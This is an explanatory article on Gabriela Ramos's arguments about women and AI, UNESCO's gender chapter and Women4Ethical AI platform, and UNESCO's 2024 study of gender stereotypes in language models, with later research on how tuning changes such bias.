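# Gabriela Ramos on gender and AI: Women4Ethical AI, UNESCO's study of bias in language models, and women in the AI workforce

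## Who is Gabriela Ramos, and what does she argue about women and AI?

Gabriela Ramos is a Mexican economist and diplomat who ran the Social and Human Sciences Sector of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, from 2020 to 2025. There she oversaw the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding standard that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. She argues that the AI industry employs too few women, that its products repeat and strengthen old stereotypes about them, and that governments have to correct both problems.

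Gender bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system describes, treats or serves people according to gender. For example, a translation program may turn a neutral pronoun into "he" for an engineer and "she" for a nurse, or a medical program may miss the same illness more often in women than in men.

### From the OECD to UNESCO

Ramos studied international relations in Mexico City and public policy at Harvard, and joined the Mexican Foreign Service. She then spent about two decades at the OECD, a Paris-based organisation that advises mostly rich countries and collects data for them. She headed its office for Mexico and Latin America, and later became its chief of staff and "sherpa" to the G20 and G7. A sherpa is the official who negotiates a summit's text before the leaders arrive.

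Much of that work concerned women. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Gabriela Ramos*, she helped develop the G20's target for narrowing the gap between men and women in the labour market, and helped create the W20, the group that advises the G20 on women. She also helped develop the G20's principles on AI, so she had worked on both subjects before she combined them. In January 2019, according to Project Syndicate's author page *Gabriela Ramos*, she and Mario Pezzini wrote in praise of new OECD tools for analysing gender inequality. Her later argument about AI reflects this background, relying much more on statistics about who takes part than on tests of what AI systems do.

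Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, appointed her in 2020. She left in 2025, though some online profiles still give her the UNESCO title. The University of Wales Trinity Saint David, which awarded her an honorary doctorate in July 2026, dates her service from 2020 to 2025. An April 2026 organisation chart from Japan's education ministry (MEXT), *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織*, marks the post as vacant, with the head of another sector apparently standing in. Mexico nominated her for Director-General in 2025, but she withdrew that August, as TimesLIVE's *Battle for Unesco* (2025) reported.

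Ramos is now a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and a research affiliate of a University of Oxford group that studies how to govern AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Gabriela Ramos*. Since 2024 she has co-chaired an international task force on what companies should disclose about inequality.

### The argument of 2022

Ramos set out her case in two texts in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In August she published an article with the World Economic Forum. She then co-wrote an expert paper for a meeting that UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, held online from 10 to 13 October. According to UN Women's *CSW67 Expert Group Meeting*, the meeting was held to prepare for the next session of the Commission on the Status of Women, the UN's main forum on gender equality.

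Ramos's argument in *Why we must act now to close the gender gap in AI* starts with internet access, well before anyone builds an AI system. In low- and middle-income countries, women were 16% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Fewer women study computing, and fewer still work in AI, write its research papers or raise money for start-ups. Men hold most of the technical and senior posts. Ramos gives a percentage for nearly every step.

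People build AI systems from data that already contain gender bias, and few women are present to object. Ramos says the systems then "replicate patterns of gender bias", and they spread the stereotypes further. Stereotypes about who belongs in technology help to keep women out of it, which is why she calls the gap "self-perpetuating".

That word covers two loops. In the shorter one, few women work in technology, so newcomers find fewer ways in and few women enter. This loop would continue even if every AI system were perfectly fair. In the longer one, biased AI systems reinforce stereotypes, which discourage women or lead employers to pass them over, so teams of men again build the next generation of systems. The gap shows up in AI either way, but AI is a cause of it only in the longer loop.

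The article gives more evidence for the start of this chain than for the end. Ramos gives figures for access, degrees and jobs, but none for how much a biased product discourages a girl from studying computing or reduces a woman's chance of getting an interview. She reports that women's share of doctorates in AI and computer science had not improved in a decade. That could be because the gap perpetuates itself, or because schools, families and employers recreate it each year. Ramos names several such outside causes, including the housework that fell to women in technology during the pandemic.

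### The heart-attack example

The expert paper uses heart attack prediction software trained mostly on data from men as an example of how biased data produce a biased system.

Developers train such software on old patient records, which list each patient's measurements and symptoms and whether a heart attack followed. Training searches for the combination of signs that best separates patients who had a heart attack from those who did not. If most of the records come from men, the software's score depends mostly on how accurate it is for men. Signs that are more common in women appear too rarely in the records to have much influence, so the finished software misses a larger share of heart attacks in women than in men.

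A developer could easily overlook this. In a hypothetical example, 800 men and 200 women have heart attacks, and the software catches 90% of the men's and 60% of the women's. That is 720 plus 120, or 840 of the 1,000. A developer who looks only at the total sees a respectable success rate of 84% and doesn't see that the software missed 40% of the women's heart attacks.

More records from women would help, and so would reporting the results for each sex. But if doctors also failed to recognise heart disease in women in the past, some sick women's records would wrongly show that they were healthy, and software trained on those records would learn to repeat the mistake. The worry is realistic. A release from the scientific publisher Frontiers, carried in Scimex's *How do we improve heart disease diagnosis in women?*, describes research which found that doctors underdiagnose certain heart conditions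 in women twice as often as in men. The same researchers used machine learning to build better risk models, which they expect to help women in particular. AI can therefore also help expose such mistakes when people look for them.

A more recent study, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025), examines the same example in chatbots. Researchers had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each write 15,000 simulated heart cases, and measured how often the patients were women. They also tested GPT-4o's diagnoses on real patients' notes. The title states their conclusion. Both models are now several generations old, so the result is more relevant to the mechanism Ramos describes than to what a patient would encounter today.

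### How a language model picks up a stereotype

A chatbot can learn a bias about patients without being given a table of them, because it learns from text people have written. Chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the right token would have scored slightly higher. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. By the end, those numbers encode grammar, a great many facts, and patterns of who tends to do what in the things people write.

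Suppose that in the training text, "The surgeon picked up" continues with "his" 70 times in 100 and with "her" 30 times. A model that predicts well will give the two words probabilities of about 70% and 30%, even though no programmer wrote a rule about surgeons. If the software then always chooses the most likely word, it will write "his" every time, turning a 70 to 30 split in the text into 100 to 0 in the output. A system can strengthen a stereotype in this way, although chatbots usually add some randomness to the choice, which reduces the effect.

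This stage produces a base model, which continues text but is not very good at following instructions or holding a conversation. To turn it into a chatbot, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the LLM towards answers that the second model scores highly.

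Tuning changes the answers a model gives in ordinary use but does not erase the base model's associations. A tuned chatbot might decline to write a crude joke about women and still describe a female job applicant as warm and a male one as brilliant. Tuning also adds the opinions of the raters and of whoever wrote their instructions. UNESCO's 2024 study of bias in language models, published while Ramos ran the sector, looked at models with and without tuning.

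### Skewed data and unrepresentative teams

Ramos makes two claims about what causes bias in AI systems, and she tends to make them together. One is that skewed data produce biased systems (the data claim), and the other is that unrepresentative teams produce them (the team claim). In one sentence of the 2022 article, she lists the shortage of women in the workforce and the bias in data sets as parts of a single problem. The two may well be connected, but the claims need different evidence and lead to different remedies.

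The data claim is fairly easy to test. A developer can train the same program once on records that are mostly men's and once on balanced records, then compare how many sick women each version misses. If the data are the problem, the developer can collect better data, give the scarce records more weight in training, and publish results for each sex. A competent team could do much of this in months.

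The claim about teams is much harder to test because it requires comparing teams that differ in how many women they include but share the same data, budget, deadline and brief. Firms rarely have such teams. The remedies, which involve schooling, recruitment, promotion and pay, are also slow.

Either claim could be true without the other. A team of men could build heart software that works for women if they had balanced records and instructions to check their results by sex. A team with as many women as men would probably build much the same faulty program as anyone else if it had only the old male records and six weeks. The claim about teams is most believable if it means that women may be more likely to ask how the software performs on women. But a rule requiring every developer to answer that question would achieve some of the same effect, whoever was on the team.

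None of this weakens the case for hiring women fairly, which Ramos makes on grounds of justice as well as bias. She calls the workforce figures "an affront to key principles of diversity and inclusion", an objection that would hold even if mixed teams built the same software. She also makes the empirical claim that the industry works better the more gender-diverse it is, but the article offers no evidence for it.

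### "Not women themselves"

In the expert paper, Ramos and her co-authors attribute the problem to institutions and social norms, "not women themselves". They reject the familiar view that women lack the interest or confidence for technical work and need encouragement. If the obstacle lies in how schools teach, how firms promote and who does the housework, encouraging women will not remove it.

Her article therefore recommends six kinds of action from UNESCO's Recommendation, which has a chapter on gender. Five concern public budgets, national digital plans, pay and opportunities, women's participation and entrepreneurship, and technical education. Only the sixth, on stereotypes and discriminatory bias, addresses AI systems themselves. At the Commission's 2023 session, UNESCO introduced Women4Ethical AI, a platform of women experts dedicated to this programme, as Digital Watch's *UNESCO spotlights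 the gender gap in the digital world at CSW67* reported.

It also explains why she thinks statistical fixes, meaning adjustments to the data or to the program's output, are not enough. One such fix is to count each woman's record four times so that women weigh as much as men in training. The heart example partly supports her. Extra weight cannot restore a diagnosis that no doctor made, and it does not affect which products a company chooses to build.

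The article overreaches here, because something that is "not enough" can still be useful. Ramos writes that the digital gender gap "will continue to exist unless we change the gendered social norms". That may be true of who works in AI, but it doesn't follow that a given system can't serve women better until norms change. A hospital can refuse now to buy software that comes without results for each sex.

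### Her emphasis since 2022

Ramos's public statements have shifted in emphasis from women in AI to the governance of AI in general. The shift had begun by December 2022, when she and the economist Mariana Mazzucato called for stronger governance of the whole sector in a Project Syndicate article. In June 2025, in the Mail & Guardian's *From code to cooperation* (2025), she wrote about the G20, open models, neurotechnology and the risk that digital tools "automate discrimination". That article lists gender equality as one value, after human rights, dignity, sustainability and inclusion, and does not include the steps of the 2022 argument.

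Her other appearances that year were similar. In *In conversation with Gabriela Ramos*, published by Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror, she talked about software that would help teachers follow their pupils' results and about UNESCO's tool for assessing how countries govern AI. Her slides on AI for the common good, *Incentivos para la Inteligencia Artificial del bien común*, opened with market trends such as AI agents, cheaper computing and rising investment.

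Ramos was running for Director-General when she said all this and needed governments' votes, so she had reason to address all of UNESCO's work. That seems a likelier explanation than a change of mind, since she retracted nothing. She did not update her evidence either, although by then chatbots had made her argument apply to far more than it did in August 2022. In July 2026, in the remarks UWTSD published when she accepted her doctorate, she spoke about social justice, collective healing and the climate, and did not mention AI.

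## What does UNESCO ask governments to do, and what has Women4Ethical AI added?

The actions that Ramos recommended in 2022 come from Policy Area 6 of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the only one of its eleven policy areas devoted to gender. It fits on a single page and has seven paragraphs, numbered 87 to 93. Every paragraph but the last begins with "Member States should".

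### The gender chapter, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 87, the most general, governments should make full use of AI to advance gender equality, and they "must ensure" that nobody violates the rights or safety of girls and women at any stage of an AI system's life. That is the only "must" in the chapter. Anyone who assesses the likely harms of an AI system should also consider gender throughout.

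In paragraph 88, UNESCO asks governments to set aside part of their budgets for schemes that support women, put a gender action plan into national digital policy, and help girls and women study technical subjects and build careers in them. UNESCO gives no amounts, so a country that pays for only ten scholarships could say it has complied.

In paragraph 89, UNESCO asks governments to ensure that AI eliminates the existing gaps between men and women rather than widening them. The gaps it lists are in pay, senior jobs, company boards, research teams, education, access to the internet and AI, and the unpaid work of running a home and caring for relatives. This is an aspiration, since no government knows how to use AI to equalise housework, for example. A ministry looking for steps it can take now would find more in the surrounding paragraphs.

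Under paragraph 90, which deals most directly with AI systems, governments should keep gender stereotypes and discriminatory biases out of these systems and "identify and proactively redress" any they find. They should also work to prevent harassment, bullying and trafficking, including online.

In paragraphs 91 and 92, which cover who builds AI, UNESCO asks governments to offer incentives to women who start companies or enter research, aim for gender balance in research teams and on boards, and enforce policies against harassment. It says public money for innovation should go to inclusive programmes and companies "with clear gender representation". Governments should encourage private investors to do the same "through affirmative action principles", which means favouring members of an underrepresented group. UNESCO uses that phrase only for private money. In paragraph 93, it offers to help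 build a collection of good practices.

Some of the most useful provisions on biased products, such as the heart attack software in Ramos's expert paper, are outside the gender chapter. Under paragraph 66, governments should require those who develop and use AI to disclose and combat stereotyping in their systems' output. Paragraph 76 encourages standards for labelling data by gender, so that a buyer can easily see what a data set contains.

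### What "non-binding" means

UNESCO's conventions bind the countries that ratify them, but its recommendations are not binding. In the preamble to this recommendation, the member states agreed to apply it "on a voluntary basis" and in line with their own constitutions. A government without a gender action plan breaks no law, and a woman rejected by a biased hiring program cannot sue under paragraph 90. Monitoring is also voluntary. Governments check their own progress, and UNESCO supplies methods and advice.

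A voluntary text can still have influence. Officials can copy its wording into a binding law or purchasing contract, and campaigners can hold a minister to a promise their country made in Paris. But someone has to do that work in each country, and UNESCO created Women4Ethical AI partly to help.

### The launch of Women4Ethical AI

UNESCO launched the Women4Ethical AI platform in the last week of April 2023, according to its press release of 28 April, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference*, an account of the platform's 2024 conference, dates the platform's start to "CSW63", the 63rd session of the Commission on the Status of Women. That session took place in March 2019, eight months before UNESCO's members asked for a recommendation on AI to be drafted. "CSW63" is probably a mistake for CSW67, the March 2023 session at which UNESCO introduced the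 idea.

Media India Group's *UNESCO launches Women4Ethical AI platform* reported that the platform began with 17 women from universities, civil society, companies and regulators. Ramos co-chaired it with Alessandra Sala of the stock-image company Shutterstock. The members were to help governments and companies ensure that women have an equal part in designing and deploying AI. According to AIwire's *UNESCO Launches Women4Ethical AI Expert Platform* (2023), they would also share research, contribute to the collection of good practices that UNESCO had offered in paragraph 93, and help carry out the rest of the Recommendation.

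That is a broad assignment for a group of 17 people with no regulatory power. The platform's early work was mainly advocacy. At a UNESCO forum in Slovenia in February 2024, for example, the members issued a statement calling for more cooperation on AI that includes women (UNESCO, 2024).

### The Outlook Study

The platform's main publication is the 58-page Outlook Study of October 2024, which has a prologue by Ramos. UNESCO (2024) printed it in advance for discussion at a conference in Paris.

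The report examines how many women take part in AI, whether governments consider gender when they regulate it, and how it affects equality between men and women. It illustrates these effects with case studies on healthcare, work, stereotyping by generative AI, surveillance, and violence against women. Such case studies can show how harm happens, but not how common it is. The report also reviews methods for doing better, such as "ethics by design", which means dealing with ethical problems while building a system instead of after its release. The IEAI's *UNESCO Women4Ethical AI Conference* describes this mix of policy review and case studies. Caitlin Corrigan, who contributed to the report, heads the IEAI, a German research institute.

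The study concluded that most countries had not addressed gender equality in their AI policies, and that those which had were "often only scratching the surface", in the words of UNESCO's conference account. In a later count of 138 countries, 24 mentioned gender in a national AI strategy and 18 included substantive measures, according to *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, a page from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* attributes the count to a 2025 UN Women study.

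So about one country in six mentions gender, and about one in eight does so with any substance. These figures partly disagree with the Outlook Study, because by UN Women's count three-quarters of the countries that mention gender treat it more than superficially. Much depends on what counts as substantive and on which countries are included. A country with no AI strategy has nowhere to mention gender, so it should not be counted with countries whose strategies leave women out.

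Even so, the numbers are poor for a text that UNESCO's members had adopted four years earlier. Some countries wrote their strategies before 2021 and may not have revised them since, but that can't explain all of the other 114. The Asian Development Bank found the same pattern in its region, where most national AI strategies don't explicitly address gender equality, according to Global Government Forum's *Asian Development Bank calls on governments to harness AI for gender equality*. Jayathma Wickramanayake, who leads UN Women's work on digital technology, told UN News (2026) that this was "a real policy gap that was left wide open".

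The Outlook Study ends with nine recommendations for carrying out the gender chapter. According to its abstract (UNESCO, 2024), their main themes are comprehensive data, targeted measures and inclusive policy-making. The call for data deserves the most attention, because nobody can tell whether the other measures work without separate figures for men and women in AI. The Outlook Study points out that few sources provide them.

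The abstract also describes the gender chapter as "a concrete commitment by 194 Member States", which is too generous. UNESCO had 193 members when they adopted the Recommendation, and the 194th, the United States, rejoined only in 2023. The commitment is also not very concrete, since it sets no amounts or deadlines and each country may apply or ignore it.

### The Paris conference

The platform presented the study at UNESCO's headquarters on 30 October 2024. The programme included panels on investment in women's companies, data about women, AI credentials and online violence (UNESCO, 2024). Ramos moderated the final panel, in which national representatives discussed what their countries could do. The listed speakers included Courtney O'Donnell, then the US ambassador to UNESCO, which the United States announced nine months later that it was leaving.

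Another panel dealt with the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a set of questions UNESCO uses with governments to assess how prepared a country is to govern AI. This may be the platform's best way to have an effect. If the questions cover women, officials have to look for the answers, and a missing answer is harder to ignore than a paragraph in a declaration.

At the conference, Ramos repeated her view that technical fixes are not enough and called for political commitment and "dedicated budgets". She also signed a letter of intent with the Adecco Group, a Swiss recruitment and staffing company, to work together on women's inclusion in the labour market and the responsible use of AI. Adecco is a sensible partner because recruiters decide whose applications an employer sees. But a letter of intent only states a plan to cooperate, and UNESCO's account of this one mentions no budget, target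 or date, and no commitment by Adecco to test its own software for bias.

### The platform since 2025

Most of the visible activity since then has been in South Asia. A regional chapter started in January 2025 at a conference that Ramos attended in Kerala, India, according to AMMACHI Labs' *South Asian Chapter of Women for Ethical AI Launched at Amritapuri* (2025). By December it had 55 members in six countries, more than three times the global platform's membership at launch. UNESCO's regional office and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, an Indian university, co-chair the chapter.

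The annual report of the Women for Ethical AI South Asia Chapter, *Impact and Activities 2025* (2026), illustrates the work of such a network. Members spoke at conferences, held a webinar and took part in a consultation on India's readiness assessment. Their LinkedIn campaign about the harms of AI to women reached 7,183 people. The report also credits a partner podcast with more than 3.5 million views, but that total may include views from before the chapter was involved, since the podcast began in December 2023 and the chapter joined it in May 2025.

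In February 2026 the chapter helped organise a panel at the India AI Impact Summit, where speakers called for audits of AI systems, as Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UNESCO Hosts Panel on Women in AI at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. On 7 July, members of the wider network joined a session at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Globethics' *Gendering AI* (2026). On 9 July the chapter launched its own Outlook Study in New Delhi, as Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's *Building an Equitable AI Future* (2026) announced.

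The regional study grew out of the complaint about missing data in the global one. It combined education, labour and census figures with a database of research papers, policy documents and interviews to create a first baseline for women's participation in AI across the six countries. Repeating the study in a few years would show whether participation has changed.

It is less clear who has run the global platform since Ramos left UNESCO. The description in *UNESCO Women4EthicalAI Network*, which the International Association of Universities updated in June 2026, names neither Sala nor a successor to Ramos.

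The same description lists four objectives: promoting AI governance that takes account of gender, supporting policies and funding that do the same, advancing women's participation and leadership in AI, and sharing knowledge and good practices. An earlier version, in Woman Digital's *Women4Ethical AI*, put support for the Recommendation as a whole first. The newer list is narrower and names funding explicitly, which fits what Ramos asked for in Paris. None of its objectives is to test AI systems or get a particular one repaired.

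### Has anything changed as a result?

The platform has produced two studies, a statement, a conference, a letter of intent, a regional chapter and many panels. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, the UN's own catalogue of AI projects, lists the platform's output as "networks/event/research". There is no demonstrated case of a law, budget or product that is different because of this work.

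The closest example of a change to government policy comes from the Indian state of Telangana, where members of Women4Ethical AI's South Asia chapter helped review how the state's guidelines for buying AI could affect women. The chapter says this "helped strengthen the inclusivity and accountability" of the government's AI, but it does not identify a clause that the state added, removed or rewrote.

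This is a pity, because purchasing rules are a promising way to influence suppliers. If the guidelines made suppliers of diagnostic software report how well it works for each sex, a company with bad results would have a reason to improve its product. The chapter could publish the guidelines from before and after its review to show whether the review added such a requirement.

UNESCO set up the platform to help carry out the Recommendation, but it has yet to show that any government did something it would not have done anyway. Such effects are hard to trace because UN Women, development banks and national campaigners press governments in the same direction. If a country adds a gender section to its next AI strategy, several organisations can claim the credit. Policy also moves slowly, and three and a half years is not long.

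### The political objection

Some critics would not want the platform to succeed. Their case has two parts, and both have support in UNESCO's text.

One objection is that the gender chapter calls for preferential treatment. If a public fund gives weight to "clear gender representation", as paragraph 91 recommends, a mixed team with a slightly worse product may win a grant over three male founders who have the best available software for detecting breast cancer. The men would lose the grant because of their sex, and women whose cancers the better software would have found would also lose out. Critics think a government should treat applicants as individuals, and that past unfairness to other women does not justify unfairness to these men.

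The other is that "stereotype" is a political judgement which UNESCO presents as a technical one. If most surgeons in a country are men, a language model that usually writes "he" for a surgeon might be repeating a prejudice or reflecting a fact. Somebody has to decide which, and paragraph 90 asks governments to make sure the model's answer is corrected. Corrections can also go wrong. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced images that showed historical figures as the wrong race or sex, apparently because its developers had tried too hard to make its pictures diverse.

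President Donald Trump's administration has made the second argument official policy. His July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that can distort facts about race and sex, and cites the altered historical figures as one example.

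In the same week, the State Department announced that the United States would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. It accused the organisation of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and of focusing too much on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, one of which is gender equality. It also objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine and to what it called anti-Israel rhetoric. The withdrawal is therefore about much more than gender, and neither announcement was aimed specifically at Women4Ethical AI. Still, the platform does almost exactly what the administration objects to, and most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

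The best reply is that a biased system fails the people it is supposed to serve, whatever anyone thinks of diversity programmes. Amazon once built a program to rate job applicants and trained it on records of earlier hires, most of whom were men. The program learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as ITPro's *Tech workers fear generative AI could "drive women out the workforce"* recounts. A woman who had captained a women's chess team would have lost points for it. Amazon had abandoned the program by the time the story became public in 2018. Marking down such résumés is preferential treatment of men, and anyone who wants employers to judge applicants as individuals should object to it too.

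Heart software that misses more heart attacks in women is also inaccurate, so a government that wants truthful AI has good reason to ask for results by sex before buying it. The order and paragraph 66 are similar in that both use state power to hold developers accountable for what their systems produce.

But the reply supports only part of the gender chapter. It justifies testing products and correcting their errors, including with public money, but not choosing which companies to fund by counting the women in them. To justify that, UNESCO would need either an argument from fairness that its critics accept or good evidence that teams with more women build systems that work better.

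## What did UNESCO's 2024 study of language models find, and does it still hold?

The case for testing AI products depends on evidence that they treat women worse than men. *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), a short report on language models from OpenAI and Meta, is the best-known such evidence from UNESCO, Ramos's organisation. The researchers found open sexism in a model that had not been tuned with human feedback, and milder stereotypes in the tuned version of the same model. All the models date from 2019 to 2023, so these results describe older models. Later studies are more mixed, and some systems favour women.

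### Who made the study

Nineteen researchers wrote the report, ten of them at University College London. Others worked at Northeastern University in the United States, Research ICT Africa, and the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana, which operates under UNESCO's auspices. IRCAI led the work, according to GCG, a research institute that contributed to it. According to a disclaimer at the front, the ideas are those of the authors and "not necessarily those of UNESCO". But the recommendations at the back begin "UNESCO calls on", so readers could reasonably take the whole report as UNESCO's position.

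Ramos does not seem to have had any part in the study. She is not among its authors, and UNESCO's press release quoted Azoulay instead of her. The report's document code begins with CI/DIT. RegHorizon's profile *Cédric Wachholz* shows that this stands for the Digital Innovation and Transformation Section, which Wachholz heads, in UNESCO's Communication and Information Sector. Ramos ran a different sector. The agenda in UNESCO's *Gender Transformative Policy to Advance Digital Inclusion* lists Wachholz as a presenter of the report at a UNESCO webinar, and the head of his sector, Tawfik Jelassi, commented on the findings in Inside Telecom's *UNESCO Demonstrates Gender Bias in OpenAI and Meta AI Tools*. The study matters here because it tests Ramos's claim that AI systems repeat the stereotypes in their data.

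### Names, careers and families

One test used Ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than writing text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists, so a search engine can use the lists to find a page about doctors when someone types "physician". The researchers checked whether the lists for men's names were closer to those for career words, and the lists for women's names closer to those for family words.

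For each name, they would take its average similarity to the career words and subtract its average similarity to the family words. A positive score means that the name is closer to careers. The size of the bias is then:

effect size = (average score of men's names − average score of women's names) ÷ standard deviation of all the scores

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. Suppose Paul scores 0.07, John 0.01, Amy −0.01 and Lisa −0.07. The men average 0.04 and the women −0.04, a gap of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.05, so the effect size is 0.08 ÷ 0.05, or 1.6. That is very large, since this effect size can't exceed 2 when the groups are the same size.

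An effect size measures how clearly the two groups separate, and it can be large even when the gap between them is tiny. If all four scores were a hundred times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.6, but the difference might be too small to change any search result.

The researchers found a strong, statistically significant link in Ada-002 between gender and career or family, but their text gives no effect size. Women's names were closer to words such as "home" and "children", and men's to words such as "salary" and "executive". They found no significant link between gender and science or technology, although earlier studies had found one in people and in older models.

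This result is awkward for Ramos because her argument that the gender gap in AI perpetuates itself relies on stereotypes about who belongs in technology, and this test did not detect that stereotype. The researchers point out that tests of this kind can confirm a bias but can also miss one, so the stereotype may still be there.

Links between words matter mainly if they affect what a system does. Lim and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), one of whom co-wrote the UNESCO study, examined this in *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful*. They adapted the word-association test so that they could give it to a chatbot as a written task. Their results correlated with those of the embedding method and better predicted which models would make biased decisions.

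### How much respect a sentence shows

For the sentence-completion test, the researchers gave models the start of a sentence, such as "The woman worked as a", and let them finish it many times. They then scored each sentence for "regard", meaning the respect it shows for the person it describes. "The woman made a living as a well-respected engineer" counts as positive, and a sentence about a man known for his bad habits counts as negative. A cheerful sentence can still show low regard, as in "She was delighted to be ironing her husband's shirts again", which gives the woman a lowly role.

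The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, with Meta's Llama 2 and ChatGPT. Llama 2 produced sexist content about 20% of the time, including "The woman was regarded as the property of her husband." Its sentences about gay people were negative about 70% of the time, and GPT-2's were negative about 60% of the time. ChatGPT's sentences were positive or neutral more than 80% of the time for every group.

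The 20% figure is less reliable than it looks. The scoring method sorts sentences into positive, negative and neutral, and the researchers do not explain how they decided which ones were sexist. In their summary, the prompts mentioned a person's gender, but in the main text they mentioned gender "along with sexual identity". The researchers also do not report the number of sentences or a comparable figure for men. If Llama 2 had written degrading things about men 15% of the time, the gap would be only five points. Still, the quoted examples are bad enough to show the problem without a score.

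### Jobs and stories

The researchers also had GPT-2 and Llama 2 complete sentences about British and Zulu men and women at work. In the completions, British men were drivers, caregivers, bank clerks and teachers. British women were prostitutes, models or waitresses in about 30% of the texts. Zulu men's jobs included gardener, security guard and teacher, while Zulu women were domestic servants, cooks or housekeepers in about 20% of the texts about them.

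The researchers also found that the models wrote more repetitively about women than about men of the same nationality, and more repetitively about Zulu people than about British people. They suggest that this is because the training text contained less about women and Zulu people. That explanation is more convincing for Zulu people than for British women, about whom much has been written.

For the last test, the researchers asked Llama 2 Chat, the tuned version of Llama 2, for four sets of 1,000 stories, one set each about a boy, a girl, a man and a woman, and looked for words that were unusually common in each set. Stories about boys mentioned treasure and the sea more often, and stories about girls mentioned magic and gardens more often. Stories about women mentioned a husband more often than stories about men mentioned a wife.

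None of this is offensive, and a parent reading one such story probably wouldn't notice anything. A list of unusually common words can make a small difference look large. If "treasure" hypothetically appeared in 40 of 1,000 boys' stories and 10 of 1,000 girls' stories, it would be four times as common for boys, yet 960 of the boys' stories wouldn't mention it.

The researchers then added nationalities. Stories about people from poorer countries had more hardship, labour and village life, while those about people from richer countries had more love and exploration. Stories about women from poorer countries featured weaving, but they also had more words about study and careers than stories without a nationality, so the stereotypes were not entirely traditional.

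### How the press release differed from the report

Most people who know of the study know it through UNESCO's press release *Generative AI*, whose full title includes the phrase "alarming evidence of regressive gender stereotypes". Its most striking finding is that one model described women in domestic roles four times as often as men. The release attributes this to Llama 2, according to the text in Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024).

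The report's running text does not contain that figure or the percentages behind it, so the claim could mean 4% of women and 1% of men, or 80% and 20%. The closest result is the 20% of texts about Zulu women, but the researchers give no equivalent figure for men. UNESCO's press office may have had data that isn't in the report, but anyone who repeats the number should attribute it to the press release.

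The release also claims "unequivocal evidence of bias against women" in content from each of GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. That is too strong for ChatGPT, which the report includes only in the sentence test, where it did well. The researchers conclude merely that tuned models "may not be entirely bias-free". The finding about names and careers came from Ada-002, which the release does not list. The release also lists a doctor instead of the caregiver among the British men, which removes the one job that didn't fit the stereotype.

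A more consequential claim is that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, "exhibited the most significant gender bias". In the sentence test, GPT-2 and Llama 2 were base models, while OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT with human feedback. The tuning could account for the whole difference in bias, and so could the models' size or age, so the result is weak grounds for a minister to conclude that open models are more dangerous.

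A fairer test would compare ChatGPT with Llama 2 Chat, which is both open and tuned. The researchers used Llama 2 Chat to generate stories but left it out of the sentence test. They evidently did not think openness was the problem, since they recommend that governments encourage open-source models and require them for sensitive uses, where outsiders may need to inspect them.

Leona Verdadero, a UNESCO specialist in digital policy, gave a better reason to worry about these models in Tech & Learning's *UN Research Sheds Light On AI Bias*. She said that small companies, often in developing countries, build products on free models and can pass on the bias without knowing it. That was a good argument in 2024, and it is still a reason to test the models those companies use now.

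### Has tuning solved the problem?

The researchers acknowledged that the models might have seen the test sentences during training, and that a laboratory test may not resemble real use. They also noted that bias tests are often only in English, and that too few examine how gender combines with race. Later researchers have worked on several of these problems and studied whether tuning removes bias or only changes it.

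*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) gives the most detailed answer on tuning. The researchers studied a small version of OLMo 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI publishes as it stood after each stage of training. They had the base model and three successively tuned versions write 19,200 short narratives about people in 15 occupations. The researchers stated the person's gender for half of the narratives and left the model to choose it for the other half.

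When the model determined a character's gender, tuning made female characters more common. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first stage of tuning and 3.14 times after the last. If half of the base model's characters had been women, that would mean about 76% after the last stage. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, women made up a larger share of the characters than of actual US workers.

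The stereotypes about jobs remained, however. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be women, and mechanics and carpenters the most likely to be men. Tuning had made women more common in almost every occupation, but it had not much changed how the occupations ranked by their share of women.

These results complicate Ramos's claim that skewed data produce skewed systems. In the examples the developers used for the first stage of tuning, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Yet the model moved towards women, and the researchers could not explain the shift from those data.

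When the researchers stated the person's gender, the base model showed slightly more regard for women than for men. Tuning reduced regard for both, but less for women. This looks like the opposite of the 2024 result, in which tuned ChatGPT did best, but the prompts may partly explain this. The researchers told the tuned versions to cover a person's challenges as well as their skills, whereas the base model continued an opening passage. A person's job mattered far more than their gender. The gap in regard between teachers and mechanics was about ten times the gap between women and men.

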